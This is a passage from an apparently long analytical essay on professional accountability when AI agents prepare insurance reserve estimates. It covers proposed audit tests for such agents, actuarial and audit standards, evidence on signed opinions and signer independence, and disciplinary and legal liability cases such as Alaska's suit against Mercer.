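*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work. Agents run standard reserving methods and draft explanations of what has changed, while the actuary keeps control of the methods and a log records any overrides. The paper treats the agents' explanations as hypotheses to investigate. This seems more sensible than ignoring them, since a wrong explanation can still point the actuary to something worth checking. However, the reserving system is only an illustration. The paper's experiments tested AI on deciding whether to insure small businesses, using invented applications.

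### Testing the conditions

The preprint sets out a test for each condition, which an insurer's auditor or a regulator could run.

1. To test reproducibility, the tester regenerates every figure in a set of reports from the stored records, without using the agent. One important figure that does not match is enough to fail. The tester also gives the agent the same data twice, in separate sessions, to find where its choices vary.
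2. To test traceability, the tester lists the important judgements in each report and looks for their origin in the log. The tester also counts explanations that sound plausible but contradict the log.
3. To test contestability, the tester overrides the agent at each type of decision and checks that the change reaches the final report. Over the following months, the insurer records how long reviews take and plants deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

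The planted errors are the most useful part because they test whether the signer is still checking. The author would presume that the review has weakened if review times fall and the insurer cannot show that the system has improved, and would treat missed planted errors as proof.

The preprint reports no measurements, and its author has yet to run these tests on any system. The evidence on complacency comes from studies of other work, not of actuaries reviewing reserves. The author also discloses designing and operating AI tools for reserving and pricing. The examples of failure come from that experience, which could also give the author an interest in rules that favour a particular design. The argument is therefore a well-reasoned prediction about actuaries, and nobody has yet shown how often it comes true.

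### The moral crumple zone

If the actuary barely reviews the agent's work and the reserve proves too low, the actuary may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where blame fell heavily on the operators and pilots.

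Actuarial rules could produce the same result. Standard No. 41 makes the actuary responsible for any important assumption they do not attribute to somebody else. If an agent picked the factor of 1.5, there may be nobody else to name. The company that built the agent and the manager who allowed one afternoon for the review may never have to explain themselves.

An actuary has more control than a pilot in an emergency, because the actuary has weeks to decide and can refuse to sign. The comparison works best for an actuary employed by a company that has cut its reserving team because the agent now does the team's work. That actuary could refuse in theory, but would have no colleagues to redo the analysis and might lose the job.

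### What the standards require when AI does the work

A paper by the American Academy of Actuaries on generative AI, which produces text and other content, notes that American actuarial standards on data, communication and modelling cover the technology even though they were written before it.

The modelling standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, is the most detailed of the three. Under it, in force since October 2020, actuaries should test a model and check that its results reasonably represent whatever it is modelling. If somebody else built the model and the actuary cannot fully see how it works, the actuary should disclose how far they relied on it and make a reasonable attempt to learn its original purpose, how it generally works, what its results are most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations.

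The UK is stricter about understanding. The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) general actuarial standard, TAS 100, requires actuaries to understand the models they use. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) on models warns that an actuary who still cannot understand an AI model after analysing it may be unable to comply, and may need to reconsider using it. In one example, an actuary choosing among five models for pricing motor insurance passes over the three most accurate because they are harder to understand or explain.

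In another example, which comes close to the reserving agent, an actuary wants to replace a conventional reserving method with a neural network, a type of model that learns patterns from data. The actuary records the random settings so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation, and tests the model on data it has not seen. A reserving expert and a machine learning expert then review the work. The FRC adds that generative AI may require different steps, but does not list them.

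Under the British guidance, an actuary who uses an assumption from a colleague's model is responsible for whether the assumption is appropriate, and the colleague is responsible for the model. An AI agent that suggests a factor has no professional duties, so the signer would presumably be responsible for both.

The IAA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) applies the international reliance rules to AI models that insurers buy from vendors. It encourages actuaries to validate the results independently and to secure contracts that allow audits, and states that actuaries "remain accountable for the use of vendor models". The paper is educational and not binding. It also says that some AI systems do not fit the definition of a model and so would fall outside an insurer's existing rules for models.

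A reserving agent could therefore fall outside both the rules on other people's work, which are written for work done by a person, and the rules on models. The model rules are written for something that turns data into results by a method the actuary can describe, but an agent may choose the method itself.

### What firms were doing

The best evidence on practice comes from research that the FRC commissioned from the UK's Government Actuary's Department. Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson (2023), in *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, surveyed 104 people, mostly actuaries in the UK, and interviewed 37 in the first half of 2023. Respondents rated their use of AI at 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extensively). Use was highest in general insurance and newer fields of work.

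Most participants said their organisations had not changed their formal rules for AI, because they thought the existing ones worked. Staff often adapted informally, mainly by working harder to explain results. A few organisations required more senior approval or fuller documentation.

Two findings are consistent with the risks described in the preprint. Too few people had the skills to review AI work, and some organisations responded by presenting AI results in measures that reviewers already knew. This makes review easier, but it may also make the work seem more familiar than it is. Reproducibility, the preprint's first condition, was often a low priority, and participants disagreed about what the word meant.

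The study was done before AI agents could do a whole reserve analysis, and some firms may have tightened their rules for checking AI since. No survey response mentioned ChatGPT, but nearly every interviewee discussed it a few months later. The researchers aimed the survey at actuaries who already used AI, so the wider profession may have been less prepared.

### Have the reliance rules changed?

The preprint states that, as of mid-2026, no major actuarial standard-setter had rewritten its reliance rules to cover AI agents. That still appears to be true, although several revisions are under way:

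- The IAA is revising its international standard. Greg Martin, who chairs its standards committee, named the growing use of AI as one of the reasons (Martin (2025), in *Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*). A near-final version followed in April 2026 (Martin (2026), in *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*), and the Canadian Institute of Actuaries was still commenting on it in June. National bodies can choose whether to adopt the result.
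- Canada plans to amend its own standards. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), published in May, asks for views on changes to cover the use of AI.
- American standard-setters are revising No. 41, the communication standard. The changes they highlight in the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Approves Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* concern its scope and disclosures, and do not mention AI.
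- Australia published a technical paper on adopting AI in August 2026. Its guideline on general actuarial practice still dates from March 2020, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Data Science and AI Professional Standards and Guidance*.

Auditors are ahead of actuaries in one respect, because in March 2026 the FRC published guidance for audit firms on AI agents and generative AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. The FRC could build on this guidance if it wrote a version for actuaries.

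### Actuaries already sign for models they did not build

Many actuaries would reply that none of this is new. *Actuarial Judgment Elevated*, in The Actuary Magazine, compares AI with the profession's move from hand calculation to computers, which changed the actuary's job without ending it. Nobody calls an actuary's signature on a reserve opinion a formality today, even though the actuary has not checked the spreadsheet program's arithmetic.

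Catastrophe models are the stronger precedent. In the late 1990s, American insurers were setting prices with models of earthquakes and hurricanes that actuaries had not built. The Actuarial Standards Board approved a standard for using such models in June 2000. Under the current rules, an actuary who relies on experts in another field does not have to become an expert in it, and can consider whether those experts are qualified, whether other specialists have reviewed the model, and whether the model meets any standards that apply.

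The preprint agrees with this reply that if conventional code calculates the 94.5, checking the code is a familiar job, but it disagrees about the choice of 1.5. An actuary chooses the question that an earthquake model answers, and can learn a lot from one test about how the model will behave next time. An agent may choose both the question and the answer, and may choose differently on another day.

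Insurers could also test the agent's judgement on old claims that have since been settled. They could give it only the data available when the reserves were set, then compare its estimates with the eventual cost and with human actuaries' estimates. Standard No. 56 suggests testing models against past results. None of the preprint's three tests does this, so an agent could pass them all with reserves that were consistently too low. This is a serious gap, because a complete log does not ensure that there is enough money to pay policyholders.

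A good result would justify more trust in the agent's suggestions, as long as the agent had not learned the later figures in training. But the result would describe the agent's average performance, while the actuary signs for one insurer on one date. Past results elsewhere cannot show whether the example insurer's lower limit should be 1.4 or 1.45. A human actuary cannot be sure either, but one who has thought about the choice can defend it when the regulator asks.

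## Does a named signer make the estimate more accurate?

There is little evidence that an actuary's signature makes reserve estimates more accurate. Supporters of a licensed signer for AI assume that it does, and so do critics who expect the signature to become a formality with AI.

The cleanest test would compare similar insurers with and without a signed opinion to see whose reserves came closer to the eventual cost of claims. American regulators made that almost impossible in 1990, when they agreed to require an opinion from nearly every property and casualty insurer. Researchers have instead reviewed the opinions of insurers that failed or whose reserves fell short, and compared insurers' own actuaries with outside consultants. Others have studied what happened when auditors had to sign their work by name.

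### What failed insurers had on file

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Study of Insurance Company Insolvencies from 1969-87* (1990) surveyed state insurance departments about all 153 property and casualty insurers known to have become insolvent in those years. The departments answered for 105 of them, and in 81 of those cases nobody had signed an opinion on the reserve.

The 81 cases mostly reflect the state of the law. About 50 of the 105 insurers failed before 1982, when hardly any state required an opinion, and about 30 more failed later in states that still didn't require one.

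The 24 opinions that did exist are a poor test of actuaries, because a company officer could sign one after declaring themselves competent. Actuaries signed at least 11 of them. Low reserves helped cause the failure of five of those 11 insurers, but of only one of the nine whose signers were known not to be actuaries. The committee suggested that insurers with doubtful reserves were more likely to hire an actuary, which could explain the difference. Almost every study of signers has a similar selection problem.

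A second study covered 70 insurers that failed from 1988 to 1990. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010), 42 of them had an opinion, but actuaries had signed only seven of the 35 opinions the researchers obtained.

By the 2000s the signer had to be a qualified actuary, so the 2010 report is a fairer test. Its committee examined 36 insurers that failed between 2005 and 2009 and looked for the opinions from the five years before each failure. It found 89:

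- All but one said the reserve was reasonable. The other was qualified, meaning that the actuary could not judge part of the reserve.
- 43 warned of a risk of material adverse deviation (a shortfall large enough to matter).
- 33 said there was no such risk.
- The other 13 did not mention the risk or were too vague to classify.

In some cases, rising claims costs used up an insurer's whole surplus within a year or two, and the actuary had not warned of the risk. In one, the actuary had explicitly denied it.

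An actuarial opinion covers a company's reserve and makes no promise that the company will survive, so the 88 favourable opinions on insurers that later failed were not necessarily wrong. Many of these insurers were small and new, and sold one type of insurance or worked in one state. They grew too fast, charged too little or bought too little reinsurance, and could have failed for those reasons even if the actuary was right about the reserve.

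The share of failures caused by low reserves is also uncertain. In the first two studies, state officials named low reserves as a cause in 58% and 62% of the failures they could explain. The 2010 committee found no single main cause and noted that bad management often leads to low reserves and low prices.

Even so, the committee was unimpressed by the opinions, most of which did not discuss the company's main risks. One insurer had a record of poor results and moved in and out of types of insurance within a year or so. Its actuary gave a warning but did not mention either fact.

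It is hard to judge whether 43 warnings is a good result, because the committee looked only at failed insurers. Those warnings appeared in 57% of the 76 opinions that gave a clear answer. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 insurers are going to fail and actuaries warn about six of them. If actuaries also warn about 57% of the sound insurers, a warning is useless, because about 1% of insurers will fail whether or not they get a warning. If actuaries warn about only 10% of the sound insurers, nearly 6% of the insurers with a warning will fail, compared with less than 0.5% of the rest. The committee's figures are consistent with both cases.

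### The largest shortfalls

The 2010 report also covered insurers whose reserves had proved much too low, whether or not they failed. In 2002, American property and casualty insurers found that the reserves they had recorded a year earlier were $23 billion short. Thirty companies accounted for about $18.4 billion of the shortfall, which cost 27 of them more than 10% of their surplus within a year. Only 12 of the 30 had received a warning in their 2001 actuarial opinions.

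As more claims came in, it became clear that nine of the 30 companies would have been insolvent in 2001 if they had recorded what their claims eventually cost. At least 11 others would have fallen below one of the capital levels at which regulators act. One company's capital ratio dropped from 486% to 114% in a year, and there was no sign of trouble in either of its two previous opinions.

Yet 80% of the 30 companies were still selling insurance and in reasonable financial health when the committee looked back at them. Most were very large or had large parent companies, and the claims would take many years to pay, so they had time to raise prices and find new capital. Small insurers with claims due soon would not have had that time. A reserve can therefore be badly wrong without any policyholder losing money.

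Actuaries could not have foreseen all of the shortfall, which included asbestos claims that went back decades and costs from the September 11 attacks. Critics still blamed them for getting the reserves wrong or for letting management record too little. In PropertyCasualty360's *Are Actuaries Hiding The Bad News?* (2004), Joseph Dailey, a lawyer specialising in reserve disputes, called actuaries "an inviting target" but said that in many cases they were blameless even when their estimates were far off.

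### What the 2004 rule changed

Regulators had already begun to rewrite the instructions for opinions. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, signers before 2004 had to comment on the risk of a shortfall only if they thought it was serious. Under the new instructions, they had to address the risk, name the factors behind it and state the amount they considered material.

The committee found that opinions discussed risks more thoroughly from then on, but warnings remained rarer than it expected. Among the 30 insurance groups with the largest shortfalls in 2008, 19 had a warning that year, compared with nine of 30 in 2006. Some of the 2008 groups were victims of the financial crisis, including the mortgage and financial insurers that filled five of the top six places, but thirteen others had also been on the list the year before.

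The actuary's choice of materiality standard explains some of the missing warnings. One actuary signed for two related companies whose reserves kept proving too low. From 2004 the actuary used a standard of 25% of surplus and reported no significant risk, although one of the companies would have been insolvent if it had recorded the full cost of its claims at the start. A standard can also be too low. A large reinsurer's actuary set it at 5% of surplus, which the committee thought was within the normal range of error for a company of that kind. The reinsurer received a warning every year, so readers could not use the warnings to tell a bad year from an ordinary one.

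Reserves improved after 2004. The table shows how many insurers lost more than 10% of their surplus in a single year because their earlier reserves had been too low.

| Year | Share of insurers |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 15.5% |
| 2002 | 16.8% |
| 2003 | 15.7% |
| 2004 | 11.1% |
| 2005 | 5.9% |
| 2006 | 4.2% |
| 2007 | 4.8% |
| 2008 | 5.2% |

The improvement is not clear evidence that the new rule worked. Each figure reflects reserves recorded by the end of the previous year, so 2005 is the first year the new opinions could have affected, and the improvement had started by then. Additions for old asbestos claims had also become less frequent, and rising insurance prices had given companies the money to strengthen their reserves.

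Separate data support this explanation. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, compared the reserves of several hundred American insurers with updated figures from five years later. On average, the reserves recorded at the end of 2001 were too low by 3.5% of the insurers' assets. The average shortfall had fallen to 0.3% by the end of 2003, a year before any actuary signed under the new instructions.

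### The failures that never happened

The strongest argument for signed opinions concerns prevented failures, which nobody can count. Suppose the example insurer's management wants to record a reserve of 75, when the lowest amount its actuary considers reasonable is 81.3. The actuary objects, and management grudgingly records 82. The public then sees the same favourable opinion it would see for an insurer that never had a problem.

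A committee of the American Academy of Actuaries recognised in 1990 that it could not estimate how many insurers actuarial opinions had saved, because it had studied only insurers that failed. It had heard anecdotes about insurers that avoided failure because an actuary found low reserves, low prices or unsuitable reinsurance in time.

This makes it hard to interpret a record in which 88 of 89 opinions are favourable. The threat of an unfavourable opinion may work so well that actuaries rarely have to issue one, or actuaries may be giving in to insurers. If the example insurer's actuary had lowered the bottom of the range to 75 instead of insisting on 81.3, the public would have seen the same favourable opinion.

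A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by comparing insurer failures in states that required opinions early with failures in states that required them late. New York began requiring opinions from its own insurers in 1981, about 23 other states followed by 1989, and the rest came under the national requirement in 1990. The comparison would exclude most large insurers, however, because they worked in so many states that at least one already required an opinion. The remaining companies would be small and local, and there may be too few failures among them to show a difference.

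American regulators may already have better evidence in the confidential summaries that insurers file. Five or ten years after a filing, a regulator could check whether the actuary's estimate or management's figure was closer to what the claims actually cost. That would show whether actuaries know something that management ignores, and whether the gap narrows once the actuary has to sign.

Governments that introduce signers for AI could plan for this problem from the beginning. The trial of AI Architects that NiFhaolain and colleagues proposed would supply a comparison group without signers, which research on actuaries lacks. The trial would be much more convincing if the government chose at random which projects got an architect. If developers chose, the riskiest projects might hire architects first, and architects would look as bad as the actuaries did in the 1990 study.

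### Who employs the actuary

If a signature restrains management, it should matter whether the signer depends on management for a salary. Researchers test this with the five-year reserve error, which is the insurer's original estimate of its claims minus its updated estimate five years later. For example, at the end of 2006 the American insurer Nationwide Mutual estimated the cost of its recent and older claims at $35.86 billion. By 2011 its estimate for the same claims had fallen to $35.69 billion, so the error was about $170 million. A positive error like this one means the insurer set aside too much, and a negative error means it set aside too little.

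The error includes bad luck as well as bias, but over thousands of cases, bad luck should affect employed and outside actuaries about equally.

Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012), in *Loss Reserves and the Employment Status of the Appointed Actuary*, used data on Canadian insurers from 1995 to 2010 and found no systematic difference in the size or direction of reserve errors between actuaries who were employees and those who were consultants. Reserves were also fairly unbiased overall, which they called "welcome news" for the profession and the regulator.

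The American evidence is less reassuring. Weiss, Cheng and Lin studied 7,455 observations from 1999 to 2010, each covering one insurer for one year. Employees signed for 28% of the observations but about 60% of reserves by value, because large insurers are more likely to have their own actuaries. The researchers separated weak insurers from healthy ones because a weak insurer has a stronger motive to hide its condition. An insurer counted as weak if it failed at least four of the twelve financial tests that regulators use to decide which insurers to examine.

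The researchers matched each insurer that used an employee as its actuary with a similar one that used an outside actuary, to make the comparison fair. The table shows their results in dollars for an insurer with $100 million in assets. It covers the period before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting rules for publicly traded companies.

| Type of insurer | Reserve with an employed actuary, compared with an outside one |
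|---|---|
| Weak, not publicly traded | $3 million lower |
| Healthy, not publicly traded | $0.3 million lower |
| Weak, publicly traded | $0.5 million higher, which could be chance |

Based on the study's averages, $3 million would be about 7% of such an insurer's surplus. Many actuaries set their materiality standard between 5% and 20% of surplus, so some would consider the difference important by itself. The effect disappears among weak insurers that are publicly traded. Weiss and colleagues think this is because investors watch those companies more closely.

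In a second test, weak publicly traded insurers with outside actuaries recorded higher reserves after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, while matched insurers with employed actuaries hardly changed theirs. This suggests that stricter rules work better when the signer is independent. But the result depends on the matched comparison, which had only 455 observations of weak insurers. In the full sample, the two groups increased their reserves by almost the same amount.

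Healthy publicly traded insurers also set aside more after the Act, though most of them were already setting aside too much. Their estimates therefore became more cautious and less accurate. Policyholders may prefer the extra caution, but customers who pay higher premiums because of it may not.

The main result also calls for caution. An insurer that wants a low reserve may prefer to have an employee sign, and matching on size, growth and types of insurance cannot fully account for that motive. Insurers whose employees signed were still subject to outside review, because accounting rules require it. The sample excluded companies with extreme errors and those that did a lot of reinsurance or workers' compensation business. These exclusions are standard in this research, but they remove many insurers of the kind that had the worst shortfalls in 2002.

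The Canadian and American results may be compatible. When Weiss and colleagues analysed all the insurers together, the actuary's employer made no difference, as in Canada. It mattered only when they separated weak insurers from healthy ones. The American system may also leave more room for pressure, because the figure is management's to begin with.

### Actuaries who help to run the company

Some employed actuaries are also company officers, who help make management decisions and receive bonuses that depend on profits. Their position is a milder version of Roy Ranson's double role at Equitable Life. Kamiya and Milidonis (2018), in *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion*, compared these officers with other employed actuaries at American insurers between 2007 and 2014. The average five-year error was 1.02 for officers and 2.19 for the others.

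These figures are probably percentages of the insurer's assets, the usual scale in this research. If so, an insurer with $100 million in assets would have set aside about $1 million too much when an officer signed the estimate and $2.2 million too much when another employee did. Both groups were too cautious on average, but the officers were closer to the right figure.

However, officers had fewer estimates that were exactly right and more that were too low, which the average does not show. An actuary who is $5 million too high for one insurer and $5 million too low for another has an average error of zero, but the second insurer's policyholders are in more danger. The researchers found that the differences were associated with motives to reduce tax and manage reported profits. They concluded that managers' interests were overriding the actuaries' independence and that regulators should be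 concerned.

### The same promises, different figures

Signers can differ in more than their employer. *Who Measures Long-Term Liabilities?* (Lauletta, 2026) examines whether replacing the actuary changes the estimate. Lauletta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used data on more than 200 American public pension plans between 2001 and 2022. Some plans changed actuarial firms during that time, which let Lauletta separate the effect of the firm from the condition of the plan.

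Some actuarial firms regularly reported healthier pension plans than others, largely because they assumed that investments would earn more. A higher assumed return makes a pension due in thirty years look cheaper today. Lauletta estimated that if every plan had used a firm stricter than 90% of the others, the plans would have reported $552 billion more in liabilities in 2022, an increase of 8.8%. With a firm stricter than 75% of the others, the increase would have been $134 billion.

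On average, plans that changed firms did not report very different finances right away. But when a plan moved from one small firm to another, its reported finances improved and its required contributions fell, so some plans could get a more favorable estimate by switching firms. Lauletta also found that after a firm was sued for malpractice, its other clients reported stronger finances, the opposite of what a deterrent should produce.

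Pension actuaries work under different rules from insurance actuaries, and a pension plan's board approves the main assumptions. The study also compares firms rather than individual signers. It is still a useful check on whether professional standards lead qualified people to similar answers.

### When auditors had to give their names

These studies can't show what happens when the law first requires a name, because the actuaries in them were already named. The closest evidence comes from auditing, where a senior accountant called the engagement partner leads the accounting firm's work on each company. Audit reports in some countries used to carry only the firm's name. When the law began requiring the partner's name too, researchers could compare audits before and after the change.

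The UK now requires the engagement partner to sign the audit report personally. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, examined the first year under the rule. Audit quality cannot be observed directly, so they used indirect signs. One was abnormal accruals, the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow that business conditions do not explain. High abnormal accruals can mean that managers are manipulating the figures.

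After Britain began requiring audit partners to sign their reports, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met a profit threshold that can tempt managers to adjust the accounts. Auditors also qualified their opinions more often and charged higher fees. Carcello and Li found generally similar results when they compared British companies with matched ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, so a worldwide trend is a less likely cause. Liu (2017) found in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* that analysts following British companies also had better information afterwards, partly because of better audits.

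In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies in the United States, suggested a similar rule under which partners would sign in their own names. A group representing large investors supported the idea. The accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations and that a signature would expose them to more lawsuits. After six years of argument, the Board settled for a weaker rule. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name, but since January 2017 the firm has had to name the partner on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public.

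The first studies of this rule disagreed. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audits, higher fees and faster reports in the first year. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found similar improvements when it simply compared each company with itself a year earlier.

The researchers then checked whether the rule had caused the improvements. Some companies had already been naming their audit partners to shareholders, so the rule changed little for them. If audits improved equally at those companies, the cause must have been something else. A second comparison group was companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule began. Compared with these groups, companies under the new rule showed no significant effect on eight of nine measures of audit quality. The exception was that they became quicker to report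 bad news than good news. Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had named partners early, but not relative to the second group.

Cunningham and colleagues' result is the more reliable one for the first year because they used comparison groups. They also estimated that any effect on the eight measures was at most modest, so they probably did not miss a large improvement. However, their sample covered audits from only five months, and the rule could have had slower effects.

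### Why the British and American results differ

The British rule required a personal signature, while the American rule required only a name on a form. American regulators argued in 2009 that signing has a psychological effect. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and closer oversight than partners in most other countries, so being named may have added little. Both are reasons to expect a larger effect in the UK, but the studies cannot show which matters more. Differences in method may also play a part.

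American auditors who doubt that a company will survive the next year have to say so in a going-concern warning. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave more of these warnings once the rule required them to be named, and that more of the warnings proved to be false alarms.

Investors appear to use the names. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) describes a study which found that when a company had to correct its past accounts, share prices at the same audit partner's other clients fell 0.86 percentage points more than at other affected companies. The researchers, one of whom advises the Oversight Board, argue that naming becomes more useful as each partner builds up a public record, an effect nobody could have seen in the first year. The drop shows that investors think a partner's mistakes reveal something about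 the partner's other audits, but it cannot show that investors are right.

Public records might also lower the quality of work. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a mathematical model in which a named partner can use a good record to get a better job elsewhere. To prevent this, an accounting firm may give its best partners less suitable clients, which makes audits worse. The model shows that this could happen but does not estimate how often it does.

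An American appointed actuary signs personally, like a British audit partner, but works in a country with a lot of lawsuits and a regulator who reads the opinion. State regulators already know who signed each opinion, so they could compile the kind of record that investors now use for auditors, showing how often each actuary's reserves proved too low and how often a warning came before a large shortfall. They would have to adjust for some actuaries taking on weaker insurers, or the most useful actuaries could end up with the worst records.

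In the auditing research, named auditors became more cautious, and some of their extra warnings were wrong. An actuary with a public record to protect might likewise insist on higher reserves and give more warnings. Fewer insurers would run short, but the estimates could be less accurate, with policyholders paying for the extra margin through their premiums.

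## Does personal liability change what signers do?

Naming a signer should make them more careful only if a bad opinion can hurt them. Actuaries do face this risk, but it is small. Professional bodies discipline few of them, and when a bad estimate leads to a large payment, the money usually comes from the actuary's firm and its insurers. The individual mainly risks losing their reputation and the right to keep signing.

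### The routes to a penalty

| Route | Who brings the case | What they must show | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The actuary's professional body, usually after a complaint | A serious breach of the profession's code or standards | The actuary, through a reprimand, suspension or expulsion, and in the UK sometimes a fine |
| Removal by a regulator | The insurance regulator | The actuary is incompetent, unfit or has a conflict of interest | The actuary, who loses the post |
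| Loss of pension-signing rights (US) | Staff of the federal Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries | The actuary failed in their legal duties to a pension plan, or did not meet the entry requirements | The actuary, who can no longer certify pension plans |
| Civil suit | The client, or the liquidator if the client has failed | Careless work or a broken contract caused a loss | Usually the firm and its insurers |
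| Criminal prosecution | Public prosecutors | Usually dishonesty or recklessness, beyond reasonable doubt | The individual |

To win any of these cases, an accuser has to show that the actuary did something wrong in reaching the opinion, not just that the reserve was low. A claimant in a civil suit must also show that the opinion caused the loss.

### How often professional bodies act

In the United States, complaints go to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline. The board can dismiss a complaint, with or without guidance to the actuary, or counsel the actuary privately. In serious cases it recommends discipline to the actuary's professional association, which makes the final decision. The table shows how the board closed recent cases, according to its *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026).

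| Year | Complaints closed | Dismissed | Counselled | Discipline recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 63 | 56 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 16 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Since 1992 the board has closed 716 complaints and recommended public discipline in 54, or fewer than two a year. Of the 24 complaints it handled in 2025, 11 concerned pensions and 5 property and casualty work. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many involved a reserve opinion.

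On August 12, 2026, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) publicly suspended Sing W. Lee from membership for a year over a report valuing a fund's medical and life insurance benefits for retirees. Its disciplinary committee found material breaches of the rules on integrity and skill, qualifications, professional standards and communication. The penalty fell on Lee personally, but it did not by itself end his right to certify pension plans, because he is also an enrolled actuary and the Joint Board controls that status.

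The British figures are similarly low. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, which has more than 34,000 members, received 13 complaints in the year to May 2025, down from 23 the year before. It defines misconduct as behaviour that falls "significantly short" of what the public or other members might reasonably expect. According to its *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025*, the eight complaints it accepted for investigation included exam cheating, forged documents, a criminal conviction and a breach of confidentiality.

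None of the cases listed concerned an insurer's reserve. The closest involved a former member who made errors in a report valuing a pension for a divorce and then failed to take responsibility for them. The former member accepted the panel's proposed reprimand and £2,000 fine. Another member received the same fine, plus £13,604 in costs, for offensive posts on social media.

Australia has a similar pattern. On the Actuaries Institute's *Disciplinary Scheme Notices* page, five of the nine notices from March 2020 to November 2025 concern students or people sitting exams. A tribunal can establish fairly easily whether a student shared an exam paper. Showing that an actuary should have used 1.45 instead of 1.4 as the lowest acceptable factor is much harder, because competent actuaries could disagree about it.

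The Financial Reporting Council investigates British cases that raise wider public concerns. In the year to March 2026 it opened seven investigations into auditors and accountants and imposed £18.2 million in penalties. It opened none into actuaries, according to its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*.

### The right to sign for a pension plan

American pension actuaries face a stronger sanction, because federal law reserves the work for people on the Joint Board's register. The IRS's *Enrollment of Actuaries* (2023), a manual for the board's staff, sets out the process:

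1. A client, another actuary or a government agency reports the actuary.
2. A staff lawyer investigates and, if the evidence supports a case, sends a letter setting out the allegations. The actuary has 30 days to respond.
3. The executive director can issue a private reprimand alone. A suspension, typically for six months to five years, or a removal from the register needs the actuary's agreement.
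4. If the two sides cannot agree, the case can go to an administrative law judge. An actuary who is removed must wait at least five years before applying to return.

The board's staff also check the training records and personal tax returns of a random sample of actuaries every year. The manual describes no random check of the pension certificates themselves, so an actuary who signs careless certificates can pass these checks.

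It is hard to know how often the board uses its powers. The IRS's *Current rosters* page lists active actuaries but gives no disciplinary totals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the public could inspect a list of suspended and removed actuaries at the executive director's office.

### Alaska sues its actuaries

The largest payment over actuarial work was $500 million, a sum too big for any individual, and it came from a consulting firm, Mercer. The firm had advised Alaska's pension plans for public employees and teachers. In December 2007 the Alaska Retirement Management Board sued Mercer, claiming that its miscalculations had led the state to put too little money into the plans, according to *Alaska’s Pension Fight*, a FactCheck.org article. The disputed work ran from 1992 to 2004, and the claim grew from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Mercer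 Settles Lawsuit With Alaska Retirement Management Board for $500 Million* (2010).

The board accused Mercer of negligence, breach of contract and fraud. It also alleged that executives had known about material errors and concealed them, according to Insurance Day's *Mercer acturial error ‘mistake in judgement’*. If the board had proved its case, Mercer could have owed punitive damages and three times the loss.

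Mercer argued that even if its estimates were wrong, they had cost the plans nothing, because an estimate does not change what a plan owes its members. Compass Lexecon, which describes this defence in *State of Alaska v. Mercer*, supplied the expert who rebutted it for Alaska, so it is not a neutral source.

Suppose a plan will have to pay pensions worth $110 million, and its actuary estimates $100 million. The plan owes $110 million either way, but the state contributes too little in the meantime, and the fund misses the returns it could have earned on the missing money. The state, though, could spend that money on something else. It would be similarly hard to establish the loss in a lawsuit over an insurer's reserve, since a low reserve does not make the claims more expensive. The loss comes from what management did because it believed the figure, such as selling policies too cheaply.

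The two sides settled on 11 June 2010, a month before the trial was due to start, so no court decided who was right. Mercer paid $500 million without admitting liability. The firm was worried about the size of the claim, the technical complexity of the case and a jury drawn from an area where many people belonged to the plans. The state acknowledged that a stock market crash and rising health care costs had caused some of the shortfall. After legal costs, the plans received about $403 million, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Alaska Settles with Former Actuary*.

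Mercer paid the Alaska settlement, and insurance covered $100 million of it. The Alaska Department of Law's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual Release* (2010) lists Mercer companies and their parent as the paying side and names no individual actuary. According to Susman Godfrey, which represented Milwaukee County, Mercer also paid the county and its pension system $45 million to settle another negligence case two weeks into a jury trial, but denied the allegations.

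### HIH and the reserve with no margin

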